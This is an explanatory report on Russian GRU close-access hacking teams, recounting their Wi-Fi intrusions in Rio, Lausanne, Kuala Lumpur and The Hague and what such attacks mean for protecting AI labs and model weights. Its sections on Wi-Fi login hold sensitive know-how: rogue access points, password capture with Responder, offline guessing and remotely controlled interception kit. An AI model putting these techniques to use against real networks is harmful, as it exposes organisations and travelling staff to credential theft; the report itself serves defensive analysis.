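# GRU close-access hacking teams and the security of AI labs and data centers

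## What close-access hacking is and who does it

Close-access hacking means breaking into a computer network, or intercepting its traffic, with people or equipment physically near the target. The equipment may be an antenna in a parked car or a laptop in the hotel where the target's staff are staying. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, has sent officers abroad to do this since at least 2016, according to the US prosecutors who charged seven of its officers in October 2018. The prosecutors also call it "on-site" hacking.

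The teams in that case targeted sports officials and chemical weapons inspectors. AI labs and data centers could face similar attacks because they too have offices, Wi-Fi and staff who travel. Some also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Sources disagree on whether close access includes breaking into a Wi-Fi network from nearby. *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2014) divides the routes into a computer system into remote, close and social access. In remote access, the intruder is elsewhere and usually connects over the internet. In close access, someone nearby installs hardware or software on the system. Social access works through a person the organization already trusts, such as an employee who is bribed, tricked or disloyal. The Council classed wireless intrusion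 as remote access, presumably because the intruder touches nothing. American, British and Dutch officials who describe the GRU's operations call it close access, because the hacker has to come within radio range. Their usage agrees with the earlier *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, 2007), which defines close access by physical proximity alone.

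The blog post *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018) describes close-access methods ranging from a microphone that picks up talk in a nearby building to equipment that collects the stray signals computers give off. Unlike an insider, a close-access hacker has no badge or account, though the distinction isn't always clear. The National Research Council describes a test in which a team of authorized attackers scattered USB sticks around an organization's parking lots and smoking areas. People plugged 75 percent of them into a computer, so the attackers got their software inside without going in themselves.

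### Why a service accepts the risk of travel

Close-access hacking makes little sense when a team can reach its target over the internet. The National Research Council writes that close access generally costs more than remote access, carries more risk and is harder to do. A hacker in Moscow can keep trying after many failed attempts, but an officer caught in a foreign parking lot can lose the equipment, the cover story and the ability to travel abroad again in one evening. A team can also only be in one place at a time.

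According to the *Indictment* in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, GRU teams flew to their targets when remote hacking had failed to capture login details, or when the accounts they had captured lacked the privileges to reach the information they wanted.

Being nearby can let hackers into networks that they can't enter over the internet. Some networks have no internet connection, or none that accepts logins from outside, and can be reached only by cable or radio. Others accept logins over the internet but have stricter requirements for them. For example, an organization may require multi-factor authentication (a login that needs something besides a password, such as a hardware key) for email from home but only a password for the office Wi-Fi, on the assumption that anyone in range belongs there. A hacker with a stolen password who can't log in from Moscow can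 then log in from the street outside. GRU hackers relied on this gap in 2022, when they reached a Washington organization through a neighbour's computer.

Staff also take their access with them when they travel. An official who connects to headquarters from a hotel room uses the hotel's network, however good the defences at headquarters are. The indictment repeatedly mentions hotel Wi-Fi.

The consequences of getting caught have also been bearable. States usually send foreign spies home instead of trying them, partly in the hope that other states will do the same for them. The Dutch put four GRU officers on a plane to Moscow after catching them in The Hague in April 2018. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* interprets the officers' carelessness as a sign that the GRU thought the risk was low. The officers were later publicly exposed and criminally charged, and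 the UK Government's *Profile* (2025) of the GRU reports sanctions on two of them, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov. For an officer who lives in Russia, the main loss is probably foreign travel.

Explanations differ for why the GRU sends officers to hack a target in person. The Atlantic Council's *GRU 26165* (2022) points out that the known trips mostly concerned investigations embarrassing to the Russian government, which suggests that the Kremlin's image was the priority. It also notes the prosecutors' explanation that officers travel because the remote hack did not work. Both could be true if the GRU considers travel only for politically important targets and sends officers once a remote hack has failed. If so, an organization that hardens its internet-facing systems may make a visit more likely, provided that it holds something the GRU wants badly.

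### The GRU and Unit 26165

The GRU is the intelligence directorate of the Russian General Staff. Its Unit 26165, also called the 85th Main Special Service Center, is at 20 Komsomolskiy Prospekt in Moscow. Lab52, a security research group, reported in *(Cyber) GRU (VII)* (2019) that the GRU's decryption service occupied the same address in Soviet times. The unit may therefore have grown out of a codebreaking office. The investigative outlet VSquare traced one recent recruit, a star student at Bauman Moscow State Technical University who had learned there how to crack passwords and hack servers, and who secretly joined the unit on graduating in 2024.

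Security companies name hacking groups based on the traces they leave, often before anyone can tell who employs them. Unit 26165 is most commonly called APT28 ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat"), and its many other names include Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard and BlueDelta. The UK Government links the unit to the theft of data from the German parliament in 2015, the hack of the US Democratic National Committee in 2016 and the leak of more than 21,000 emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017.

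Most of its work is still remote. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), published in May by the US National Security Agency and agencies from ten other countries, describes a campaign against dozens of organizations, including technology companies involved in getting aid to Ukraine. The hackers guessed passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited software flaws, all of which they could do from Russia. Antoniuk's *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign* (2026) reported in October that the security firm Symantec had attributed a new set of intrusions to APT28. One of them, at a naval shipbuilder, began when an employee opened a Word document in July.

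The travelling officers are a small part of the operation and depend on the rest of it. According to the indictment, Ivan Yermakov researched the victims, their staff and their networks, sent the deceptive emails, and supported colleagues in the field remotely. Artem Malyshev monitored the malware that the unit had planted. Dmitriy Badin, an assistant head of department, supervised and prepared tools. Morenets and Serebriakov did the travelling, in some instances on diplomatic passports. Serebriakov was a senior officer, with the rank of deputy head of directorate. The team on the ground needs to stay only long enough to break into a network and transfer the access to Moscow, where colleagues can search for and copy what they want.

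The unit of the other two officers in The Hague, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin, is less certain. Prosecutors call them military intelligence officers without naming a unit, and the Dutch described them as human-intelligence support for the two hackers. The investigative group Bellingcat linked Minin's car registration to the GRU's training academy, as the Atlantic Council recounts, which led to speculation that another part of the GRU had lent the two men out. The UK Government has since said that all four men were acting for Unit 26165.

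A separate unit, 74455, handled publicity. It acquired and maintained online accounts for an invented activist group, the "Fancy Bears' Hack Team", and the conspirators used those accounts to release athletes' stolen medical records.

Other states also carry out close-access operations. The US Special Collection Service, run jointly by the CIA and the NSA, works covertly from inside American diplomatic buildings, with CIA officers getting physical access and NSA officers operating the interception equipment, according to *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective*.

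### How Wi-Fi login works and how it fails

Wi-Fi uses radio, so a signal meant for a laptop on the third floor also reaches the street. A directional antenna can pick it up from farther away than a phone could. What a stranger can do with that signal depends mostly on how the network checks who is joining.

On a home or small-office network, everyone uses the same password. To check that both sides have it without transmitting it, the device and the access point (the box that transmits the network) exchange random numbers, and each mixes those numbers with the password to compute a check value. If each side's value is the one the other expected, both must hold the same password, and they encrypt the session with keys derived from it. A stranger who records the exchange has the random numbers and a check value, and can leave and test guesses against the recording until one produces the right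 value. Whether this is practical depends on the password's length. Eight random lowercase letters allow 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion, and a computer that tests a million a second gets through them in two and a half days. Sixteen random letters and digits, with capitals, would take the same computer more than a quadrillion years. WPA3, the current generation of Wi-Fi security, prevents guessing from a recording because each guess needs a fresh exchange with a live device or access point.

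Larger organizations mostly run enterprise Wi-Fi, on which each user or device logs in with its own credentials. These are often a username and password, and often the same ones the person uses for email. The access point passes the login to a central server. Before the device sends anything secret, it should check the server's certificate, a digital identity document signed by a trusted issuer, and set up an encrypted channel. Unlike with a shared password, administrators can cut off one person without changing anyone else's login. But anyone within range can log in with a password stolen elsewhere.

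Certificate-based login replaces the password with a secret key held on the device. The server sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. The server proves its own identity in a similar way. Recording the exchange doesn't help an intruder, because the next challenge will be different and there is no password to guess. To get in, the intruder has to take over a device that already holds a key, steal the key, or subvert the system that issues certificates.

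Someone who only listens from outside a wireless network with sound encryption can still learn the network's name, roughly how many devices are active, when they are busy, how much they send, and often the make of the equipment. Hardware addresses are sent unencrypted, although recent phones and laptops change theirs to make tracking harder. Some enterprise logins also expose the username. The listener cannot read the content of the traffic. An open hotel network may not encrypt the radio link, but most websites and email services encrypt the traffic between the device and their own servers. A listener there can often tell which services a guest is using, but cannot read the encrypted messages or passwords.

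To get further, the hacker usually has to transmit. A rogue access point imitates a trusted wireless network by broadcasting the same name. Phones and laptops rejoin familiar networks automatically and tend to favour a strong signal, so a rogue access point in a car outside can draw them away from the real one indoors. An IMSI catcher imitates a phone mast to make mobile phones connect to it in the same way.

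What the impostor collects depends on the login. On an older shared-password network, it collects a check value that the operator can use to test guesses at the password. On enterprise Wi-Fi with passwords, it collects credentials only if the device skips the certificate check or its owner clicks past the warning. It then receives the username and either the password or a scrambled version that the operator can try to guess without time pressure. On an open network, the victim joins without a password, and the operator can put up a false login page or redirect unprotected traffic. A certificate-based login gives the operator no password and nothing to replay. The hardware can be cheap. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* put the price of one pocket-sized device for imitating networks, popular with security testers and criminals, at around $100 in 2018.

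### How far the public record reaches

Nearly everything public about the travelling teams comes from governments that are the GRU's adversaries. The most detailed account is an indictment, which presents only the prosecution's case. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes the charges as "merely accusations" and the defendants as innocent until proven guilty. All seven lived in Russia when the grand jury charged them, and no trial has tested the evidence.

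The British government states how confident it is in its attributions. In the UK Government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, officials had "high confidence" that the GRU was "almost certainly" behind the 2018 attempts on the chemical weapons watchdog, but most of the evidence for that judgement is not public. In the UK Government's *Minister for Europe statement*, a minister went further and said that Unit 26165 had sent officers "around the world" for such operations, though governments have named only a few of the places.

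American, British and Dutch agencies helped one another with the investigation, so their governments' agreement does not amount to three separate confirmations. The physical evidence deserves more weight. The Dutch recovered equipment from the officers in 2018, and its connection records matched places and dates in the American case.

Intelligence services also publish for a purpose, here to embarrass and deter the GRU, and they withhold what would help an opponent. The director of the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, told reporters that the GRU team had planned to use a technique new to the MIVD, but did not explain it.

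The Atlantic Council cautions that the few known cases may not be representative. They probably overrepresent failures, since much of the known history came to light only because one team was caught with equipment from earlier operations. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often the GRU does this or how often it succeeds. The Atlantic Council found no comparable public cases for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which prizes secrecy more than the GRU does. The SVR may not send hackers abroad, or it may be better at avoiding detection.

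## Rio de Janeiro, Lausanne and Kuala Lumpur, 2016 to 2017

The GRU's first publicly known close-access operations grew out of a doping scandal. The McLaren Report, commissioned by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and published on 18 July 2016, described how the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Sports authorities then kept 111 Russian athletes out of the Summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, and the International Paralympic Committee banned all Russian athletes from the Paralympics there. According to US prosecutors, Unit 26165 retaliated by hacking the agencies and officials behind the bans and stealing other athletes' medical records.

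Many of those records are in a WADA database called ADAMS. It holds drug-test results, location details for nearly 30,000 athletes, and records of therapeutic use exemptions, which let athletes take otherwise banned medicines.

### When the GRU sends a team

According to the indictment, a team travelled when remote hacking had yielded no login details, or only accounts with too little access. The prosecutors describe this as the unit's general practice and don't link it to particular trips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence* does link it to Rio, but only as the "likely" reason for the trip.

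Before the team's trip to Rio in August 2016, the hackers apparently had too little access, although phishing (stealing passwords with deceptive emails) had already worked several times. On 4 August they posed as WADA's chief technology officer and emailed eleven of the agency's employees a link to a fake login page. About four clicked, and the hackers later got into their accounts. The next day Yermakov looked up another employee's LinkedIn profile, and within minutes the hackers had prepared a link for that person, who also clicked. On 9 August at least one more employee entered a password after receiving an email about updating Cisco software.

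The hackers therefore had several WADA passwords before the August flight. But ADAMS had its own logins, and prosecutors don't suggest that any of these employees could export athletes' medical records from it. Yermakov researched the database's password-recovery requirements on 2 August, and about a week later he read about privilege escalation (turning an ordinary account into a more powerful one). Both searches suggest that the hackers still lacked the access they needed.

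On 13 August, the day Morenets and Serebriakov travelled to Rio, WADA (2016) announced that someone had obtained the ADAMS password of Yuliya Stepanova, the athlete whose evidence had helped expose Russian doping, and opened her account. WADA found no sign that the intruder had reached any other athlete's account. An athlete's login presumably gives access to little beyond that athlete's own file, so it would not have helped anyone collect records on hundreds of others. Prosecutors did not charge the GRU officers with this theft, but SecurityWeek reported that the security firm ThreatConnect had linked the fake WADA websites of those weeks to APT28.

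emptywheel's *A Tale of Two GRU Indictments* (2018) compares this case with the hack of the US Democratic Party a few months earlier. Yermakov and Malyshev took part in both, but prosecutors don't allege that anyone left Russia for the earlier hack. An employee's stolen password let the hackers into the network of the party's congressional campaign committee, and another employee's password let them move from there into the Democratic National Committee's network. They didn't need to travel because the stolen accounts had enough access. The unit apparently didn't need to travel in December 2016 and January 2017 either, when it put malware on the computers of senior anti-doping officials at FIFA, the world football federation, and the IAAF, the athletics federation. The hackers took more than 100 documents from the FIFA official's computer, and prosecutors record no trip to either organization.

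Morenets's first visit to Rio, from 10 to 19 July, doesn't fit the rule so easily. The earliest scan of WADA's network in the indictment dates from 18 July, the day before he left, and the earliest phishing email to WADA from 4 August, so he can't have gone because the phishing emails in the indictment had failed. Earlier attempts may have failed without prosecutors finding or mentioning them. The GRU may instead have sent him to prepare for the Olympics, which were about to bring officials from many anti-doping bodies to a few hotels in one city. The dates were known years in advance, and the GRU would have had good reason to look at those hotels before the guests arrived.

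A scheduled event probably influenced the Lausanne trip too, since the officers went there for an anti-doping conference and prosecutors describe no earlier attempt to hack the Canadian organization they broke into. The GRU also didn't always send a team after phishing failed. From December 2014 to November 2015, the hackers sent phishing emails to employees of Westinghouse, the nuclear power company near Pittsburgh. Some recipients of the later emails didn't click, but prosecutors don't mention a visit. The rule therefore describes when a trip became useful, but not which targets the GRU considered worth a trip.

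### Rio de Janeiro

Almost nothing is public about what Morenets did in July. Prosecutors say the purpose of both Rio trips was to hack the Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used and keep access to them.

More is known about the second trip, from 13 to 19 August, during the Games. On the first two days Yermakov, working remotely, researched a hotel chain that was hosting officials from WADA, the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) and the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Within minutes Yermakov also looked up the Wi-Fi routers that some of those hotels used and how to break into them, including by "brute force", in which software tries one password after another. Morenets and Serebriakov could get within range of the hotels' networks, and Yermakov could find out what equipment was there and how it might be vulnerable to attack.

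All the guests' traffic passes through a hotel's router, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to lure anyone to a rogue access point. One hotel in the chain also housed the Court of Arbitration for Sport's temporary tribunal for disputes at the Games. NBC Sports' *Justice Department charges Russians with hacking tied to Fancy Bears doping attacks* describes it as a beachfront hotel where arbitrators heard doping cases, including some against leading Russian athletes. Arbitrators, officials and people giving evidence would therefore have been in the same building.

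Remote hacking continued during the visit. Between 14 and 18 August, the hackers tried 24,227 times, from 62 sources, to insert database commands into a website that USADA ran for mixed martial arts fighters. Prosecutors don't report that any attempt succeeded.

On 19 August, about 15 hours before the two officers left Brazil, an IOC anti-doping official logged in to ADAMS from a Brazilian internet address, using an administrator's username and password. The hackers captured these credentials and used them, together with the official's second login, for the Rio Games, to open the medical and anti-doping information available to those accounts. On 29 August and 6 September they exported large amounts of data. They could not access the rest of ADAMS. The first medical files appeared on the "Fancy Bears" website on 12 September, and the releases eventually covered nearly 250 athletes from almost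 30 countries. Some of the published documents differed from the originals.

Nobody has explained publicly how the hackers got the IOC official's password. The U.S. Department of Justice presents it as a result of the trip. WADA gave a different explanation in October 2016, in a summary in the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016). Hackers had sent phishing emails to WADA and IOC accounts before and during the Games, and WADA thought these had "potentially" given away some ADAMS passwords. WADA said the intrusions happened between 25 August and 12 September.

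The prosecutors' explanation draws on more evidence than WADA's. WADA's investigators were still at work and probably didn't know that GRU officers had been in Rio, because the equipment that revealed the trips wasn't discovered until April 2018, in The Hague. The prosecutors had that evidence, as well as a record of a login made in Brazil while the team was there and Yermakov was studying the routers of hotels used by IOC officials.

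But this evidence shows only timing and opportunity. If ADAMS's login page encrypted its traffic, as most do, the team would have needed a false login page or control of the official's device to capture the password. The hackers could also have taken over the official's email by phishing and used it to reset the database password. Yermakov had researched password recovery, and WADA switched off the "forgot password" feature once it discovered the breach. An on-site theft seems more likely than not, but WADA's explanation remains possible.

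### The American official's password

A second theft in Rio is harder to attribute to the travelling officers, because they had left for home on 19 August. A senior USADA official arrived later that month and connected to USADA's systems in Colorado Springs over the hotel's Wi-Fi and other wireless networks in the city. On 6 September, while the official was still in Rio, the hackers captured the passwords for the official's mailbox and for USADA's virtual private network, which staff use to reach the organization's systems from outside. The mailbox held more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of athletes' test results and prescriptions. Over the following week the hackers tried the official's login on 33 USADA systems and failed on all of them, and prosecutors don't say why.

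In *U.S. Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania attributes the compromise of the official's email account to the on-site operations in Rio. The grand jury also charged Morenets and Serebriakov, along with the three hackers in Moscow, with identity theft over the official's login. That charge covers helping others to use the login, so neither man had to be in Brazil on 6 September. The U.S. Department of Justice is more cautious about the cause and says only that the official used Wi-Fi in Rio and that the hackers obtained the credentials during the stay. The Department also places the compromise of USADA's network after 12 September, whereas the indictment dates the stolen passwords to 6 September and describes the later attempts on USADA's systems as unsuccessful.

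The best explanation is that the team left behind a way into the network. If it had taken control of a hotel router or planted a device on the network, colleagues in Moscow could have kept attacking new guests after the team left. Prosecutors describe both Rio trips as efforts to maintain "persistent access" to Wi-Fi networks, and say that travelling teams handed access over to Moscow once they had gained it. This would explain the 18-day gap between the officers' departure and the theft.

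However, prosecutors don't say that the team took over any router in Rio or left a device there. They say that a number of anti-doping officials stayed in the hotel chain that Yermakov had researched, but not that the USADA official did. The official also used several wireless networks, so even proof that the hackers controlled one of them wouldn't establish that they took the passwords there.

Phishing could also explain the theft. On 19 and 25 August the hackers emailed malicious links to the personal account of a USADA board member, using the same link-shortening account as in their emails to WADA staff. If the official in Rio clicked a link in a similar message, the theft did not involve the hotel's Wi-Fi, but prosecutors record no such message. The website emptywheel confuses the two people, calling the hacked official a board member. According to NBC Sports, the victim was USADA's science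 director.

A third GRU trip to Rio is less likely, because the prosecutors' count of two operational trips covers all the conspirators, not just the two named officers. They could still have missed a later trip by a colleague, because the equipment that revealed the August visit was Serebriakov's. *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on Justice for Athletes* places the thefts in Rio during the Olympics and Paralympics but doesn't establish how they were carried out.

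If the team did leave access behind, checking for suspicious guests or cars during an event isn't enough, because a hotel's network could remain dangerous for weeks after the hackers checked out, including for people who arrived later.

### Lausanne

The Lausanne operation is the clearest known example of hackers getting into an organization through an employee's hotel. In mid-September 2016, WADA held an anti-doping conference at a hotel there, where many participants also stayed. One participant, a senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport, Canada's anti-doping agency, used the hotel's Wi-Fi to work on a laptop.

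Morenets and Serebriakov arrived on 18 September with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. Serebriakov checked in to the conference hotel and Morenets to one nearby, where other anti-doping officials were staying. Both had booked four nights. With one man in each hotel, they could work on two networks used by potential victims while looking like ordinary guests.

The next day, prosecutors say, the officers and their colleagues broke into the conference hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to reach the Canadian official's laptop. They read the official's emails and installed, or tried to install, five pieces of software. Some would let them control the laptop remotely, and some would help them collect more passwords.

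On 20 September the Canadian official happened to look in the "Sent items" folder and found an email someone else had written. It was addressed to the chief medical officer of another international sports organization, was full of typing errors and contained what looked like a malicious link. The hackers had tried to copy the official's phone signature, but it read "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen." They were apparently already using the official's mailbox to attack someone else, who would have had good reason to trust a colleague's email.

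The intrusion continued after the official found the message. From 20 September the hackers used the official's login to move from the laptop into the Canadian centre's network. They installed malware there and ran a tool for extracting hashed (scrambled) passwords. Data in the tool's file showed that Badin had compiled it. The hackers kept their access until at least 24 October, when the centre took its network offline. In December the "Fancy Bears" website published the centre's emails and data. The indictment doesn't record whether the official reported the strange message or what the centre did about it at the time.

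The evidence for this chain is stronger than for either theft in Rio. Equipment that the Dutch later seized from Serebriakov had connected to the Wi-Fi of both Lausanne hotels, and the centre's network held traces of the intrusion. Prosecutors date the attack on the laptop to 19 September in one passage and to 20 to 22 September in another. The UK Government named the Alpha Palmiers as a hotel whose Wi-Fi a GRU laptop had used. It was slightly more cautious than the Americans, saying that someone on the same hotel network had "probably" put the malware on the official's computer. It also reported that APT28 went on to compromise IP addresses belonging to the IOC.

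*APT28 Targets Hospitality Sector, Presents Threat to Travelers* (Smith and Read, 2017) describes a case from autumn 2016 that the security company FireEye examined. Twelve hours after the victim joined a hotel's Wi-Fi, APT28 logged in to the victim's computer with a stolen password. The login came from a machine on the same part of the hotel network, so Smith and Read concluded that the attacker was physically close. The hackers then spread through the victim's own network and opened the victim's email.

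Smith and Read couldn't confirm how the hackers got the password, but they suspected a tool called Responder, which the hackers used later in the same attack. A Windows computer looking for a file server or printer may broadcast the name of that device to everything on the local network. Responder replies as if it were that device. The computer then tries to log in, which sends its username and hashed password to the attacker. Twelve hours would have given the hackers time to work out the real password by guessing.

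These calls normally stay within the local network, so an attacker in Moscow can't answer them without first controlling a machine in the hotel. A guest on the same Wi-Fi can often answer them, although some hotels stop guests' devices from connecting to each other.

The victim in FireEye's case may have been the Canadian official. The season, the hotel Wi-Fi and the spread into the employer's network all match, and Responder was among the software that prosecutors listed for the Lausanne laptop. FireEye was also investigating the ADAMS breach for WADA that autumn. Smith and Read don't name the victim or the city, so this is unconfirmed.

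The people whose passwords the hackers captured in Rio and Lausanne were all away from their own offices. Prosecutors record no visit to WADA in Montreal, USADA in Colorado Springs or the Canadian centre in Ottawa. The hackers attacked all three networks from a distance, so guards and cameras at headquarters couldn't have detected them. In the Canadian case, the officers got into the Ottawa network without going to Canada because the official's laptop and login already had access to it.

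### Hotel hacking from a distance, and Kuala Lumpur

By July 2017, APT28 seemed to be trying to get into hotel networks without sending anyone. Smith and Read had "moderate confidence" that the group was behind emails sent to hospitality companies, including hotels in at least seven European countries and one Middle Eastern country. The emails had a Word document attached that looked like a reservation form. If an employee opened it and allowed its hidden program to run, it installed Gamefish, one of the tools prosecutors later listed in the Lausanne case.

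Once inside a hotel company's network, the hackers looked for the computers that controlled the guest and staff Wi-Fi. They collected passwords with a tool called Responder and spread between machines with EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. FireEye saw no theft of guests' passwords at these hotels, but it is reasonable to infer that travellers were the real target, because hotels have little else that would interest a military intelligence service. The campaign makes the theory about the USADA official more plausible, since it shows the same group seeking control of hotel Wi-Fi remotely, but it isn't evidence about Rio itself.

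The GRU kept travelling, however. In the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the director of the MIVD reported that data on Serebriakov's laptop placed its owner in a district of Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. The district housed many of the Malaysian government bodies involved in investigating Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile had shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. US prosecutors say equipment in Serebriakov's possession had connected to a hotel's Wi-Fi in the city that month.

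The UK Government went further, describing a GRU operation to collect information about the MH17 investigation. It named the Attorney General's office and the Royal Malaysian Police among the targets. The British, Dutch and American authorities did not say how the GRU tried to get in or whether it succeeded, and the hotel connection alone can't show either. It is also unclear whether the GRU had first tried remote hacking and failed. The Dutch defence minister said all the organizations in the investigation had long known of Russian interest and had taken precautions, which might have made a remote attack harder.

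The Malaysian targets were institutions in their home city, not officials at a conference abroad. Serebriakov may have used the hotel to get near the institutions' offices or to reach investigators staying at the hotel. If he was targeting the offices, Kuala Lumpur is the earliest known case in which the GRU took its equipment to the target's neighbourhood.

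## The Hague, April 2018

On 13 April 2018, four months after the Kuala Lumpur trip, Dutch intelligence officers stopped Morenets and Serebriakov in The Hague, next door to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Sotnikov and Minin, the two support officers, were with them. This is the only known operation by the travelling team that anyone interrupted.

The OPCW, which has 193 member states, oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. That April it was dealing with two cases in which Russia had a strong interest. On 4 March, someone had used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it, and the OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the poison. The OPCW was also about to examine a 7 April chemical attack in Douma, Syria, which other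 governments blamed on Russia's ally, the Assad government.

### From the airport to the car park

Onno Eichelsheim, the director of the MIVD, described the operation in a briefing on 4 October that the Netherlands Ministry of Defence published. The indictment in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania adds details, some of which probably come from a report the Dutch sent to the American authorities.

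On Tuesday 10 April the four men flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. A Russian embassy official met them at Schiphol and took them through customs. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* recounts that the Dutch newspaper NRC later identified the official as Anton Naumkin, the embassy's head of protocol. Naumkin brought them to the embassy, where Konstantin Bakhtin, whom NRC also linked to the operation, was waiting. The team then checked in to a hotel next to the OPCW.

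On Wednesday Sotnikov and Minin rented a Citroën C3 until the following Monday. They then assembled the hacking equipment in its boot, according to prosecutors. The men spent Wednesday and Thursday scouting, and photographs later found on Minin's camera confirmed their interest in the OPCW. On Thursday, for reasons that remain unexplained, all four checked in to a second hotel, also next to the OPCW.

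On Friday 13 April the team parked the car at the Marriott hotel, next to the OPCW's site, with the boot facing the OPCW building. The equipment was running by that afternoon. The MIVD intervened at 16:45. The men tried to disable their equipment, and Morenets tried to destroy a smartphone. The Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow the same day, without formally expelling them, and began to examine what they had left behind.

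Some Dutch politicians and academics asked why nobody had arrested the men. The intelligence scholar Constant Hijzen pointed out that espionage is a crime and that the authorities had caught these spies in the act (press comments collected by Leiden University, 2018). The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, answered in a parliamentary debate that December (Tweede Kamer, *Spionage door Rusland*). She said the MIVD had run a counter-intelligence operation, not a criminal investigation, and has no power to detain people. The MIVD couldn't rule out serious harm to the OPCW, and disruption was the quickest way to prevent it. Eichelsheim made the decision. The Americans did not ask the Dutch for legal assistance until 6 August, so in April there were probably no US charges on which to hold the men.

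### The equipment in the boot and the backpack

Photographs the Dutch published of the open boot show a computer, a battery, a bulky white transformer and an antenna, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *Russia dismisses suspected spy hacking as routine trip to The Hague* (2018). The antenna lay on the shelf behind the rear seats, under a jacket, and pointed at the OPCW. The jacket hid it from passers-by but would barely have weakened its signal, because Wi-Fi passes easily through cloth. Wi-Fi also passes through a rear window much better than through a steel boot lid.

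Eichelsheim said the team intended to use this equipment to hack into the OPCW's Wi-Fi, identify the people using it and intercept their logins. Prosecutors say the equipment could secretly pick up Wi-Fi signals from a long distance. Bijleveld's letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2018), mentions equipment that could manipulate Wi-Fi traffic as well as intercept it. Manipulating traffic requires transmitting, so at least some of the equipment must have been able to transmit. The team could then have set up a rogue access point to imitate the OPCW's network.

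Eichelsheim also said that the GRU wanted to infect the network. This part of the plan involved a technique new to the MIVD. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* draws on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden for clues about the technique. They describe a portable antenna system with software called BLINDDATE. One of its components redirected a target's web traffic to an NSA server, which then infected the target's computer with spying software. It apparently worked even on networks with WPA2 encryption, the standard at the time. The GRU may have had something similar, but the documents show only that the NSA could already do this in 2010.

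Serebriakov's backpack contained a second, smaller kit of several antennas, two signal boosters and a WiFi Pineapple, a cheap, pocket-sized device for imitating networks. Eichelsheim said these items could supplement the equipment in the car. They would also have been useful on their own, since a person can carry a backpack into a hotel lobby or a café. Computer Weekly's *Detail of Dutch reaction to Russian cyber attack made public deliberately* describes the attack as an attempt to break in with Pineapples, but the Dutch briefing and the indictment both place the Pineapple in the backpack and describe the equipment in the boot separately.

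### Why control over 4G matters

Prosecutors say the team could control the equipment in the boot from an attached laptop or over a 4G mobile connection. With only the laptop, someone would have to stay at the car for hours, where hotel staff might notice him and anyone who looked in would see a cable running from the laptop to the boot. With 4G, the team could lock the car and work from a hotel room, where a laptop would not stand out. Both of the team's hotels were next to the OPCW, so someone could have walked back quickly to change a battery or move the car.

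The person controlling the equipment doesn't need to be in the same country. Yermakov had supported the Rio team from Russia by researching routers. Over a 4G link, a colleague in Moscow could have operated the equipment in The Hague directly. With a working password, that colleague could in principle have sent commands over the mobile network to the car and from there over Wi-Fi into the OPCW's network, where they would have looked like traffic from a device in or near the building. Stolen passwords could have left by the same route, bypassing the OPCW's own internet connection, which its network staff could monitor.

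Neither the Dutch nor the Americans have said that the team set up such a bridge or even used the 4G link. Eichelsheim said the four were operating out of the Citroën, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018).

Leaving the car also has disadvantages. The equipment runs only as long as its battery lasts, and this team had to buy a charger in The Hague. A 4G connection creates records at the phone company. If somebody finds the car, the team loses everything in it, though the men have a better chance of getting away. In this case that advantage was limited, because Sotnikov and Minin had put their names on the rental agreement.

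### How the Dutch found the team

According to Eichelsheim, the MIVD first noticed the four men on Wednesday 11 April, during its regular monitoring of what foreign states do in the Netherlands. Information from a partner service then helped the MIVD work out that they were preparing a close-access operation and what technology they were using. By Thursday it had established that the OPCW was the target. In her letter, Bijleveld credited support from the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, and from a British service.

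Some press reports give the British a larger role. In the German weekly *Jungle World*, Wittich wrote that the MIVD had been watching the men since 10 April, after a tip from British intelligence and on the basis of its own findings. An AFP report in the Oman Observer, *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW*, says Dutch and British intelligence were trailing them. The MIVD's photograph of the men at Schiphol is consistent with surveillance from the moment they landed, but the service could also have obtained it later from the airport's cameras. NRC offered another possible explanation, that somebody had intercepted the calls of Bakhtin, who was at the embassy and constantly on the phone to Moscow.

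The difference between 10 and 11 April matters because it bears on how the men were detected. If the British knew about the trip before the men landed, the decisive information may have come from inside Russia or from intercepted messages, rather than from surveillance in The Hague. If the Dutch account is complete, routine surveillance picked up four strangers within about a day of their arrival. An embassy official had met them at the airport, which probably helped if the MIVD was already watching the embassy's staff.

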